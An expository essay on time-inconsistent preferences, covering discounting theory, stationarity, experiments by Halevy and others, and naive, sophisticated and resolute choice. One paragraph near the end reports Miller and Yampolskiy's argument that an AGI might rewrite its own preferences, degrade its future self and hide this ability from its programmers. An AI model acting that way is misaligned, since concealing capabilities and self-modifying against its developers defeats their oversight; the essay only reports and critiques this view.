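The agent may rescale its original weights as it gets older, but it may not change their proportions. An agent that cares equally about every reward up to step 1,000 and not at all about later ones satisfies this condition. An agent that always cares about the next 1,000 steps doesn't, because at each step it starts to care about a reward it previously gave no weight.

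An agent with a moving horizon can do very badly. Suppose it can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward is $1/2$ at the first step, $2/3$ at the second, $3/4$ at the third and so on. If the agent looks only at the current step and the next, it decides at the first step to wait and collect $2/3$ at the second. At the second step it sees that $3/4$ is available at the third, so it decides to wait again. It does this at every step and never collects anything. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would collect $3/4$ at the third step, as it had planned from the start. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a moving horizon of this kind. Serious trouble seems to be rare in practice, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

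They also prove that a nearly consistent agent can't lose much. They define an agent's regret as the value it loses, measured by its original weights, when it acts on its changing preferences instead of keeping to its original plan. The distance between two sets of weights is the sum of the differences between them over all the remaining dates. Up to a point after which almost nothing is at stake, the regret is at most the sum of the distances between each set of weights and the next, plus the distance between the first set and the last. So rounding errors in an exponential discount function do little harm.

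But the movements add up. In another of their examples, the agent's weights change by the same small amount at each step, and each change is enough to make it put off a reward again. Its total regret is close to the maximum the theorem allows. Someone who is only slightly inconsistent every day could lose a lot over a lifetime if her circumstances were unlucky enough.

### How exponential discounting became a norm

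Samuelson used exponential discounting in his 1937 paper but did not recommend it. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, his paper was mainly about how to measure utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. He also wrote that the idea of letting such mathematics influence ethical judgments of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". Frank Ramsey, who had used a similar model in 1928, called discounting the utility of later times "ethically indefensible" in any form.

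The philosopher Craig Callender writes in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* that Strotz's theorem gave economists a reason to think exponential discounting was better than the alternatives, because an exponential discounter's preferences can't reverse merely because time passes. Tjalling Koopmans and Kelvin Lancaster then derived the exponential form from axioms in the early 1960s, much as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived expected utility. In the version that Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, four of the five axioms are standard conditions on any utility function, and the fifth is stationarity. A 2016 textbook describes all five as axioms of rationality for time discounting.

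The argument for the axioms was that people who violate them can be exploited. Suppose Maria, who discounts hyperbolically, holds a claim to $100 on day 30. On day 0 she would pay 50 cents to exchange it for $110 on day 31, and on day 30 she would pay $5 to switch back. She would end up with the same $100 but would have spent $5.50 on the two exchanges.

Callender thinks this argument supports less than economists have assumed. Stationarity concerns preferences held at a single time. If Maria would wait the extra day a month from now but not today, she violates stationarity, but she hasn't yet reversed a preference. If she still wants to wait when the month is up, a dealer can't exploit her. The Maria whose weights are $t/s$ is in this position. A violation of stationarity implies a reversal only if preferences also satisfy time invariance, and many people's don't.

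Koopmans wrote that his postulates concerned only the ordering that guides decisions in the present, and that any question of consistency as the time of choice changes was outside his study. Galperti and Strulovici (2013) quote this passage in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* because many later writers treated stationarity and time consistency as the same thing.

Stationarity isn't very attractive without the connection to exploitation. Callender considers somebody who prefers a three-day menu of fish, vegetables, fish to one of vegetables, fish, vegetables. Stationarity for whole sequences requires her to keep that preference when both menus begin with an extra day of fish. But the first menu then has fish twice in a row, which she may dislike even if she would enjoy the second fish as much as the first. Drouhin agrees that stationarity is not an axiom of rationality. He thinks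 that time consistency is one, at least when there is no new information, and he wants economists to stop rejecting violations of stationarity as though they were violations of time consistency.

### An argument from neutrality about time

Callender offers a better argument for the exponential form. It starts from temporal neutrality, the old idea that when something happens shouldn't matter in itself, and divides it into two claims. The first is that it shouldn't matter whether an event is past, present or future. If so, the passing of time alone gives Maria no reason to change her ranking, so her preferences should be time consistent. The second is that the calendar date shouldn't matter, which is time invariance. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, which with the usual axioms implies a constant discount factor.

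Both premises can be challenged. Against the first, Callender notes that people can change their tastes without being irrational. He used to prefer chocolate ice cream to coffee ice cream and now prefers coffee, and he sees no reason to honour his old preference. Against the second, it is not obvious that being exploitable makes someone irrational. Someone who discounts by 5 per cent at every step except one, where she discounts by 4.99 per cent, could in principle be exploited, but only by a dealer waiting for precisely that step. The theorem about nearly consistent agents supports Callender here, since such a small deviation can leave her only slightly worse off by her own standards.

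The second premise seems false as stated, because birthdays matter and so does the chance of being dead by 2080. Callender follows the philosopher Katie Steele in including such concerns in the description of the outcome. Champagne on one's birthday is then a different good from champagne on another day, just as staying home as a coward was, for Maurice, a different outcome from merely missing Rome.

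This rescues the premise, but if every concern about dates goes into the outcomes, a constant discount factor no longer measures how much Maria cares about one date compared with another, which was Drouhin's point about the artefact. The only remaining requirement is that her ranking of fully described outcomes should not change just because the present has moved. That is time consistency again, so the argument depends mostly on the first premise.

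Even if the argument works, it doesn't settle the discount factor, since 0.90, 0.95 and 1 all pass. Callender thinks that to show Maria shouldn't discount at all, one would need a stronger kind of neutrality, on which even the interval between two rewards is irrelevant, and would probably have to give up the Humean view that a preference can't be irrational by itself. He claims only that he hasn't come across a better argument, not that his own is compelling.

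Strotz, whose theorem started this debate, however, saw "nothing patently irrational" in someone whose present preferences conflict with her later ones, provided that she takes the conflict into account when she plans. He even thought it irrational to follow an old plan merely because it had once been the best one. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who inherit control of an estate's income in turn. Each year the eldest living brother is in charge, and at the end of the year he dies and the next takes over. Each has his own view of how much everybody should get, and Strotz doubted that there was a neutral way to decide who was right.

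The comparison with the brothers helps Maria less than it seems to. The brothers have separate interests, so they can disagree without either being mistaken. Maria gets the money whether she chooses on day 0 or day 30, and on day 0 she could have predicted exactly how she would feel later. It is also hard to see what reason she could give on day 30 for taking the $100 that wasn't equally true a month earlier, except that the day has come. Either that is a reason, and her earlier preference ignored it, or it isn't, and her later preference is mistaken. So when only the date has changed, time consistency has a fair claim to be more than a convenience. The principle still has critics. *Time consistency and stationarity* acknowledges the intuition behind it but does not fully accept that violating it is a failure of rationality.

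### Caring about more than the next step

The usual explanation of reversals like Maria's is that people care too little about the future. Galperti and Strulovici argue that they can also come from caring about it more than the standard model allows.

Suppose Maria has won a trip to Hawaii in two weeks, and nothing else of note happens until then. If the trip has a value of $u$, the exponential sum gives her an overall well-being of $\delta^2u$ now and $\delta u$ next week. If she thinks of next week only as a week without consumption, she looks forward to the trip now but doesn't take into account that she will also be pleased about it next week. We can also rewrite the sum as $U_0=u_0+\delta U_1$. She then cares about the trip only because it affects her overall well-being next week, and has no direct concern for how she will be in two weeks. Galperti and Strulovici compare this to grandparents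 who care about a grandchild only because the child's happiness makes the parents happy.

They propose that a fully forward-looking person cares directly about her well-being at every later time. Assuming that a person's preferences have the same form at each time of evaluation, they prove that she is time-consistent if and only if her present well-being depends only on her present consumption and her well-being at the next step. A person who also cares directly about her well-being beyond the next step is therefore time-inconsistent.

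A case with three periods shows how this happens. Suppose that Maria counts well-being one period away at a half and well-being two periods away at a quarter. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be what she enjoys in each period. Her well-being in the last period is $W_3=u_3$, in the second it is $W_2=u_2+\tfrac12u_3$, and in the first it is

$$W_1=u_1+\tfrac12W_2+\tfrac14W_3=u_1+\tfrac12u_2+\tfrac12u_3.$$

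In the first period she counts enjoyment in the second and third periods equally, so she would give up 1 unit in the second to have 1.5 in the third. When the second period arrives, the 1.5 units are worth only 0.75 to her, so she keeps her 1 unit. At first she had counted enjoyment in the third period twice, once for itself and once because it would make her better off in the second. By the second period, she no longer counts the effect of her choice on the first, because that period is over.

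The weights in the last formula, 1, ½ and ½, are quasi-hyperbolic, with $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=1$. That is no accident. Galperti and Strulovici prove that if someone counts well-being $k$ steps ahead with the weight $\gamma\alpha^k$, her weights for enjoyment are quasi-hyperbolic with

$$\beta=\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma},\qquad \delta=(1+\gamma)\alpha.$$

They interpret $\gamma$ as how vividly she imagines her future well-being. Laibson and colleagues' estimates of $\beta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.95$ correspond to $\gamma=2.33$ and $\alpha=0.285$. An apparent special bias towards the present could thus result from discounting well-being at a constant rate.

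One could object that this counts the third period's enjoyment twice. If Maria feels real pleasure in the second period at the thought of the third, we could count that pleasure among the second period's enjoyments, and the case would be about anticipation. If she feels nothing extra, it isn't clear why the same enjoyment should count again. Galperti and Strulovici mean something between the two, a satisfaction that comes simply from caring about one's future, and a reader who doesn't recognise it will not accept their starting point. Still, a parent can care about a child's life as a whole as well as about particular pleasures in it, and it would be strange if someone couldn't care about her own future in the same way. If Maria can, a reversal doesn't show that she was short-sighted. She still abandons a saving plan she had good reason to make, so the argument is a better defence of her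 preferences than of her failure to plan for them.

### Coin tosses

So far Maria has known what she would get. When she doesn't, time consistency requires her to keep to the plan she made for each possible outcome. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, examine two other features that economists would like preferences to have. One is that a person's attitude to risk should be independent of her attitude to spreading consumption over time, since she might hate gambling but not mind a lean year followed by a rich one. The other is that she should not care when she learns the result of a coin toss if knowing it sooner wouldn't help her plan. Standard models can't combine both features with time consistency across all the choices a person might face.

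Under discounted expected utility, a person's preferences are time-consistent and she doesn't care when the toss happens. But the model uses a single curve for her attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption over time, so if she dislikes one she must also dislike the other. The recursive model that David Kreps and Evan Porteus published in 1978 is time-consistent and allows the two attitudes to differ, but when they do differ, she prefers to learn the result either early or late. Under assumptions common in finance, she would give up about 30 per cent of her lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early, even though she couldn't use the information. In an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in 2022, roughly 40 per cent of the subjects didn't care about the timing.

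A third model, by Larry Selden and Ivar Stux, has both desired features but is not time consistent. It replaces each future year's gamble with the certain amount that the person would accept instead, and then combines these amounts across years. Suppose that Maria would accept $\sqrt{ab}$ for certain in place of an even chance of $a$ or $b$, and that she combines the years by adding. A coin toss will settle her income for the next two years, in thousands of dollars. If it lands tails, she gets 16 and then 1. For heads, she can choose either 4 in each year or 1 and then 9.

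If she chooses 4 and 4, she has an even chance of 4 or 16 next year, which is worth 8 to her, and an even chance of 4 or 1 the year after, which is worth 2, for a total of 10. If she chooses 1 and 9, the two years are worth 4 and 3, for a total of 7. So before the toss she plans to take 4 and 4. Once the coin lands heads, there is no risk left, and she wants to switch because 1 and 9 add up to 10 while 4 and 4 add up to 8.

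Maria changes her mind because the 4 had made next year's gamble less extreme when 16 was still possible, and 16 is no longer possible. She doesn't discount at all, so she isn't overvaluing the present. One may feel that what would have happened on tails shouldn't have influenced her plan for heads. But anyone who therefore insists on time consistency in every case has to accept one of two claims that rationality doesn't seem to require: that her dislike of risk determines her dislike of uneven years, or that she should care when a coin is tossed even if she can't use the result.

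The conflict is milder in some practical problems. Kubler and colleagues show that for an investor with standard preferences of the Selden and Stux kind, the optimal plan is time-consistent if and only if, within each period, the certain return she would accept in place of her best portfolio is the same whatever has happened so far. They also calculate what she loses, when this condition fails, by being unable to commit to her first plan. For a quite risk-averse investor, the loss is very small if she is reluctant to move consumption between years, about 1 per cent if she is somewhat more willing, and about 4 per cent if she is very willing. These figures depend on one model of asset prices, and one can construct cases with large losses.

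## Halevy's experiment on whether choices change over time

Suppose an economist asks Maria whether she would like $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and then whether she would like $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31. She chooses the $100 in the first case and the $110 in the second. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) write in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* that researchers usually infer inconsistency from answers like these, given on a single day. But to predict that Maria will take the $100 on day 30, the economist has to assume that she will be as impatient then as she is today. In the example where her weights were $t/s$, she had become more patient by then.

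### Why any two properties imply the third

Take one pair of rewards, $100 and, a week later, $105. We can ask a student about them three times:

- **Opening choice:** in week 0, would she like $100 now or $105 in week 1?
- **Plan:** in week 0, would she like $100 in week 4 or $105 in week 5?
- **Later choice:** in week 4, would she like $100 now or $105 in week 5?

If her preferences are stationary, her plan matches her opening choice. If they are time-invariant, her later choice matches her opening choice. If they are time-consistent, her later choice matches her plan.

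In general, let $x$ and $y$ be any two rewards with delays $d$ and $e$, and let $k$ be the time that passes between the two sessions. Then consider these statements:

$$
\begin{aligned}
O:&\quad (x,\ t+d)\succ_t (y,\ t+e)\\
P:&\quad (x,\ t+k+d)\succ_t (y,\ t+k+e)\\
L:&\quad (x,\ t+k+d)\succ_{t+k} (y,\ t+k+e)
\end{aligned}
$$

Stationarity means that $O$ is true exactly when $P$ is, whatever the rewards, delays and dates. Time invariance means the same for $O$ and $L$, and time consistency means the same for $P$ and $L$. Suppose a student's preferences are stationary and time-invariant. If $P$ is true, then $O$ is true by stationarity, so $L$ is true by time invariance. The same steps in reverse lead from $L$ to $P$, so her preferences are also time-consistent. Each of the other two pairs of properties implies the third in the same way, and the proof also works for indifference. Halevy concludes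 that nobody can lack just one of the properties, so a person has all three, exactly one, or none.

Lena is consistent but not stationary. In week 0 she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the experimenter will never come back. The $105 in week 1 is therefore worth $94.50 to her, so she takes the $100 now. For weeks 4 and 5 she plans to wait, because both payments depend on his return, which makes the $100 worth $90 and the $105 worth $94.50. In week 4 he is there, she trusts him, and she waits as planned.

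Omar is stationary but not consistent. In week 0 he discounts by a factor of 0.97 per week, so he values $105 a week later at $101.85 and would wait in both cases. By week 4, after an unexpected bill, he discounts by 0.94, so he values the $105 at $98.70 and takes the $100. Wiegand's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, proves in general that a discount function is stationary if and only if it is exponential at each time of evaluation, with a rate that may differ between times. An experimenter who saw Omar only in week 0 would wrongly conclude that he is consistent.

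Time invariance can fail without a change of taste. The drinker in *Time consistency and stationarity* wants wine today because he had none yesterday, but he won't want it in ten days because he will have had some the day before. His answer to "wine today?" changes only because the surrounding days differ. If each option specifies what happens on those days, including past ones, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity. Halevy says he doesn't assume that preferences about one date are independent of what happens on others, but the blog post argues that his definitions do assume this. The objection seems right about wine. It matters less for a single payment of $100, though a student's other income may still affect how much she wants it.

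### Students in Vancouver

Halevy ran his main experiment in 2010 with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a delayed payment cost them no extra trouble. In week 0 each student filled in a list of twelve choices between $100 immediately and a payment a week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in steps of a dollar. Another list offered $100 in week 4 or one of the same larger or smaller sums in week 5. In week 4 the students came back and chose between $100 immediately and the same sums a week later, without seeing their earlier answers. (They also filled in lists with a tenth of the stakes, and the results were similar.)

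The amount at which a student switches to the later payment in each list indicates how much she needs to be paid to wait. Halevy could therefore check each property by comparing two of these switch points. If a student switched at $104 in her opening list and in her plan, but at $107 in week 4, she was stationary but neither time-invariant nor time-consistent.

The students knew from the start that they would choose again. In each tutorial of about 30 students, four received payments from the $100 lists and the others from the $10 lists. A die selected the line, and a coin toss decided whether the plan or the later choice would count. The coin toss gave students a reason to take both answers seriously, but a cautious student could give the same answer twice just to avoid a gamble, and so look consistent. So in 2013 Halevy repeated the experiment with a gap of five weeks. This time he told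 the students only that there would be a second part, and he paid them for weeks 5 and 6 according to their later choices alone.

Some students missed the second session, and Halevy excluded a few whose answers were hard to interpret, such as those who switched back and forth within a list. That left 117 students in 2010 and 59 in 2013. The table classifies their choices in the $100 lists. A student who is nearly indifferent between the two options on a line could switch a dollar earlier or later even if her preferences hadn't changed, so Halevy also counted switching points within a dollar of each other as equal.

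| Properties of the choices | 2010, exact match | 2010, within $1 | 2013, exact match | 2013, within $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 56 (48%) | 22 (37%) | 27 (46%) |
| Time-consistent only | 15 (13%) | 14 (12%) | 3 (5%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationary only | 25 (21%) | 24 (21%) | 12 (20%) | 10 (17%) |
| Time-invariant only | 12 (10%) | 11 (9%) | 6 (10%) | 7 (12%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 12 (10%) | 16 (27%) | 9 (15%) |

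Halevy reports that at least half the students were time-consistent, that only three-quarters of these made stationary choices, and that about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. These round numbers depend somewhat on how one counts. If only exact matches count, 48 per cent of the students in 2010 were consistent, 73 per cent of those were stationary, and 41 per cent of the inconsistent students were stationary. If a dollar's difference is allowed, the figures are 60, 80 and 51 per cent.

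On either count, stationarity was a poor guide to consistency. By exact matches, Halevy would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students if he had stopped after week 0 in 2010 and judged consistency by stationarity alone. Fifteen of them kept to their plans despite having non-stationary preferences, and 25 changed their plans despite having stationary ones.

Only three students in 2010 and five in 2013 behaved exactly like the Maria with hyperbolic weights, who would be patient in her plan and less patient, by the same amount, whenever she could have money at once. Inconsistent students also did not reliably give in to immediate money. In 2010, 37 of the 61 inconsistent students were less patient in week 4 than they had planned to be and 24 were more patient, a split that could easily be due to chance.

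Halevy suggests two reasons why students' patience might vary, roughly the same as Lena's and Omar's. Some may have doubted at first that they would be paid, and some may have run short of cash. Twenty-five students in 2010 took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, as someone desperate for money would, and only four of them were time-invariant. Without these 25, the share of consistent students rises from 48 to 55 per cent. But 15 of the remaining students were stationary and inconsistent, so a shortage of cash probably explains only part of the result.

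### Snacks a week in advance

Omar's bill raises a more general problem. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) use the term "revision design" for a study in which people choose from the same options twice, once in advance and once later. By the second choice, they may have learned something new or be in a different mood. Read and van Leeuwen published a famous example in 1998 that looks like clear evidence of inconsistency. A week in advance, 49 per cent of their subjects chose a healthy snack, but only 17 per cent did when the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again on the day.

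Strack and Taubinsky show that it isn't. Suppose that on four days out of five a person will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, but on the fifth she will feel bloated and prefer the healthy one by 5. She doesn't know in advance which sort of day it will be. Her expected gain from ordering the healthy snack is

$$0.2\times 5-0.8\times 1=0.2,$$

so she orders it. Four times out of five she will then want to switch, though she has made no mistake and her way of valuing snacks never changes. If 35 per cent of people are like her, and the other 65 per cent have the same tastes but already know how they will feel, 48 per cent will order the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent will choose it on the day. Everybody who switches will switch to the unhealthy one.

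This person satisfies what Strack and Taubinsky call time-consistent expected utility. On the day, she picks the option with the highest utility given how she feels. In advance, she picks the option whose utility on the day is highest on average, using the correct probabilities. With two snacks, her choices rule this out only if she prefers the healthy snack in advance but always prefers the unhealthy one on the day. If there is any chance that she will prefer the healthy snack on the day, we can suppose that she will then prefer it strongly enough to justify ordering it in advance.

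They prove a similar result for options that lie along a line, such as how much of a job to leave until next week. The result assumes that on the day a person always has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it on either side. If we know her complete ranking in advance, her choices conflict with time-consistent expected utility only if she ranks one amount above another in advance and always ranks them the other way later. If we know only part of her ranking, a longer chain of comparisons can also produce a contradiction. So someone who plans to leave half the job until next week, but usually leaves more, may still be consistent. She is certainly inconsistent only if she leaves more than half every time.

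This may seem too generous. If she switched to the unhealthy snack 99 times out of 100, her preference for the healthy one on the remaining occasion would have to be more than 99 times as strong, which is hard to believe. The theorem identifies which explanations the choices rule out, but an explanation that isn't ruled out can still be implausible. Strack and Taubinsky can, however, explain more ordinary reversals without such lopsided tastes. If the healthy snack is equally likely to turn out 3 units better or 1 unit worse than the unhealthy one, a person will always order it and will want to switch half the time.

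More detailed data on choices doesn't necessarily help. In another of their examples, a person plans to divide her spending equally between two periods, but in the first period she is equally likely to spend five-sevenths or one-third of the money. With a standard (logarithmic) utility function, let $\beta$ be the extra weight she puts on everything that isn't immediate, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If only her needs in the first period were uncertain, $\beta$ is ⅔ and she is biased towards the present. If only her needs in the second were uncertain, $\beta$ is 1.2 and she is biased towards the future. If she was uncertain about both in the right way, $\beta$ is 1 and she is consistent. An economist therefore has to decide what she knew in advance before estimating how consistent she is.

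The same difficulty applies to Halevy's results. He defines consistency by whether a student's ranking stays the same, so Omar counts as inconsistent even if he would have approved in week 0 of taking the money when faced with an unexpected bill. Halevy's figures are good evidence of how often students' rankings changed, but much weaker evidence of how many students had a conflict between their present and future selves.

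### Later measurements

Harrison and colleagues tested the same properties outside a university. They interviewed 413 Danes, chosen to represent the adult population, in the autumn of 2009, and 182 of them again in 2010. Each person made choices such as whether to take 3,000 kroner now or 3,300 in a year. In the first round, the estimated average of $\beta$ was 1.002, almost exactly exponential discounting, and the annual discount rate was 10.9 per cent. In the second round, $\beta$ was 0.989 and the rate was 7.5 per cent. They rejected both time invariance and time consistency for the population, so the Danes as a whole were rather like Omar. The estimates allow for people's attitudes to risk and for possible differences between those who came back and those who didn't.

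The most detailed recent study is a chapter of Wiegand's dissertation, written with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway and unpublished when he submitted it. The study followed 153 students in Oregon through up to seven surveys over twelve weeks. They chose between tickets for an earlier and a later lottery drawing, each with a $300 prize. Within a single survey, making the earlier drawing immediate did not significantly change their choices. But students were less patient on the day of a drawing than they had been about the same drawing two weeks before. Their patience had declined over the study, and this decline accounted for 72 per cent of their inconsistency.

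Wiegand and his coauthors don't think that people in general become less patient every fortnight. The change may have been specific to those students and those months, or the students may have got tired of the questions. They also had many more opportunities to be inconsistent than Halevy's students did, so unsurprisingly, 87 per cent of those who completed every survey violated each of the three properties at least once. Still, the chapter strengthens Halevy's case that a change in patience over time can look like a weakness for immediate rewards.

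However, a large review found some bias towards the present, modest for money and considerably larger for things like food. In *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated $\beta$ at 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Since Halevy, the Danish study and Wiegand all used money or chances of winning it, they may well understate how often people give in to immediate pleasures.

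But we can't tell from a value of $\beta$ what caused a reversal. The quasi-hyperbolic model assumes time invariance, so any drift in patience is measured as a bias. Wiegand gives the example of a person who becomes less patient over time. If his preferences are stationary, a researcher who compares his plans with his later choices will conclude that he is biased towards the present. If his preferences are time-consistent instead, a researcher who compares his answers on a single day will conclude that he is biased towards the future. Correcting for the drift would give $\beta=1$ in both cases.

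These experiments can show that people often depart from their earlier rankings, and that one day's answers are a poor way to predict who will. It is much harder to tell whether those people are irrational. Suppose Omar and a classmate both planned to wait for the $105 and both took the $100 in week 4. Omar had a bill to pay, while she knew of no reason to take the money that she hadn't known before. If time consistency is required when only the date has changed, the requirement applies to her and not to him, but they gave the same answers. Even if she reversed her choice every time, she might have wrongly predicted her circumstances, or she might prefer to avoid the effort of resisting available money. And a student who keeps to her plan only because she remembers her old answer counts as consistent, whatever she now wants.

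The difference between Omar and his classmate matters for anyone who wants to help them. A savings account that locked up the money until week 5 might help her, but it would leave Omar with an unpaid bill.

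## One episode or a whole evening of television

Omar's classmate planned to wait for the $105 and then took the $100. If she had known in week 0 that she would do this, she could have planned around it. Philosophers discuss foreseen changes of preference mostly in connection with temptation. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives a small example.

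Suppose Maria likes to watch an episode of a television series during her afternoon coffee break. With one episode, the break is interesting and she finishes her work afterwards. With none, she finishes her work but the break is boring. With two, she doesn't finish her work. When the break begins, at $t_1$, she would most like to watch one episode, and she would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, at $t_2$, she wants a second. If she watches it, then by $t_3$ she has gone back to her original ranking and wishes she had stopped:

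$$
\begin{aligned}
t_1:&\quad \text{one}\succ\text{none}\succ\text{two}\\
t_2:&\quad \text{two}\succ\text{one}\succ\text{none}\\
t_3:&\quad \text{one}\succ\text{none}\succ\text{two}
\end{aligned}
$$

It would make no difference if "two" were a whole evening of television. Maria learns nothing at $t_2$ that she didn't know at $t_1$, and she can predict that her preference will change. Steep discounting might cause the change, as it did with her $100, but the problem is the same whatever the cause.

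She has at most two decisions to make. At $t_1$ she can leave the television off or start the first episode. If she starts it, then at $t_2$ she can either stop or go on to the second.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive chooser ignores that her preferences will change. At $t_1$ Maria most wants to watch one episode, so she starts watching. At $t_2$ she most wants to watch two, so she continues and ends up with the outcome she ranked last when she began.

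A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. She first works out what she would choose at the last decision, then reasons back to the present. At $t_2$ Maria would choose the second episode, so if she starts the first at $t_1$, she can't count on stopping after it. Her real options are therefore two episodes or none. She prefers none, so she leaves the television off.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan she likes best at $t_1$ and keeps to it. She watches one episode and stops, even though by then she would rather see another.

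| Chooser | Episodes watched | Rank at $t_1$ | Rank at $t_2$ | Rank at $t_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | two | last | first | last |
| Sophisticated | none | second | last | second |
| Resolute | one | first | second | first |

The sophisticated Maria makes no mistake about the future and follows her preferences at the only decision she faces. Yet one episode ranks above none in every column, although strictly she has the middle column's ranking only if she watches the first episode. The naive Maria at least gets what she wants at $t_2$.

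### Odysseus and the ropes

Strotz called a person who doesn't notice the problem a "spendthrift", and described two strategies for someone who does. One is precommitment, in which she arranges now that she can't depart from her plan later, or that she faces a penalty if she does. The other is consistent planning, in which she rejects every plan she wouldn't carry out and chooses the best of those that remain. The sophisticated Maria is a consistent planner.

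The standard example of precommitment is Odysseus, whose instructions to his crew Strotz quoted at the head of the paper. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his men tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go. His options resemble Maria's. It was best to hear the song and sail on, second best to hear nothing, and worst to hear the song and steer for the rocks. Odysseus needed the ropes to get the best outcome, while his crew, with wax in their ears, got the second best.

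Most precommitments are less dramatic. Strotz had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worker who always means to save for retirement but always spends the money. She might join a scheme that automatically deposits part of her pay, penalizes withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. She could still get at the money, but the penalty makes her not want to, whereas Odysseus wanted to get free and couldn't.

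Precommitment usually requires giving something up. Suppose that at $t_1$ one episode is worth 10 to Maria, none is worth 6 and two are worth 0. She would give up anything worth less than 4 for a timer that switched the television off after one episode. Strotz thought people would use such devices far more often if they could be sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they can't be sure, they also make sacrifices to keep their options open. If Maria's boss cancelled the afternoon's work, the timer would be a nuisance, much as a locked savings account would have been for Omar.

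Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that if the preferences of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person at most kinds of task, emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. They add that economists' usual definition of rationality doesn't rule this out. Such a machine might go further than the strategies above and rewrite its own preferences, so that each date permanently keeps the weight the machine gives it now. Or it might bind its future self, perhaps by making that self less intelligent or less well informed. It might also delay the rewriting to hide this ability from its programmers. Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that time-inconsistency would make an AGI much harder to predict, and they urge programmers who have the choice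 to give it time-consistent preferences. The first step of their argument seems the weakest, because the proportion of possible discount functions that are inconsistent is poor evidence about which one a particular method of building machines would produce.

### The case for keeping a resolution

Precommitment and consistent planning both have drawbacks for Maria, and both seem unnecessary, since she could simply stop after one episode. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can do so.

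Gauthier's argument started from Hume's example of two farmers. Adam's corn ripens before Ben's. Each would rather they helped each other than harvested alone, but would most like to get help without giving any. If Ben helps first, Adam will have nothing to gain by helping him in return. Ben sees this, so he doesn't help, and both harvest alone. They would do better if Adam could sincerely assure Ben that he would return the favour, but he can do this only if he expects to see a reason to keep his word when the time comes. Gauthier concluded in 1994 that we should judge whole ways of deliberating, instead of single actions, by how well they serve a person's preferences. An action is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, even if the person would prefer a different action at the time.

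He didn't think that people should keep every commitment. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2022) quotes his condition that a person must expect her life to go better if she acts on the commitment than it would have gone if she had made none. Without her resolution, Maria would have been sophisticated and watched nothing. Even at $t_2$, when she wants a second episode, she prefers one episode to none, so she should keep her resolution.

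McClennen reached the same result by comparing the outcomes at each time. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. McClennen applied this idea to the successive stages of one person. He held that a person has reason to be resolute when being resolute is at least as good at every stage as being sophisticated. Maria gains at all three times by watching one episode instead of none. She can't improve on this for one stage without making another worse off.

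Michael Bratman defends resolutions by pointing to the role of plans in human life. People can't think everything through at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate what they do today with what they will do next month. Plans help with both, but he argues that they do so only if a person takes them seriously. Other things equal, she should keep to a plan unless there is something wrong with it, and she should consider how she will see the matter when the plan is over.

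His norm of stability applies even where nobody is tempted. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac involve such different values that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and, at its foot, just as reasonably turn back. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged Isaac's trust. Each choice is defensible by itself, yet he would have avoided this loss by keeping to either plan.

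Bratman adds a no-regret condition for cases of temptation. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide it into two parts: the person would be glad at the end of the plan if she had kept to her resolution, and she would regret it if she hadn't. Maria satisfies both, because at $t_3$ she ranks one episode above two. Bratman doesn't treat regret as decisive in every case, since people sometimes regret things for bad reasons.

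### A million dollars for an intention

In a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers a person a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it, and nothing she does in the afternoon can affect whether she gets the money. He forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

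Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, but Maria will find it hard to earn the money. In the afternoon, drinking the toxin will gain her nothing and cause her a day of pain, so she won't drink it. She knows this at midnight, and she presumably can't intend to do something she is confident she won't do.

Gauthier and McClennen think the resolute Maria can form the intention to drink the toxin because she really will drink it. She passes both their tests because at midnight, the next morning and while she is ill, she thinks it is better to be ill with a million dollars than well without it. They conclude that if she did well to adopt the plan, rationality requires her to carry it out by drinking the toxin. Other philosophers find this completely implausible and count it against the theory.

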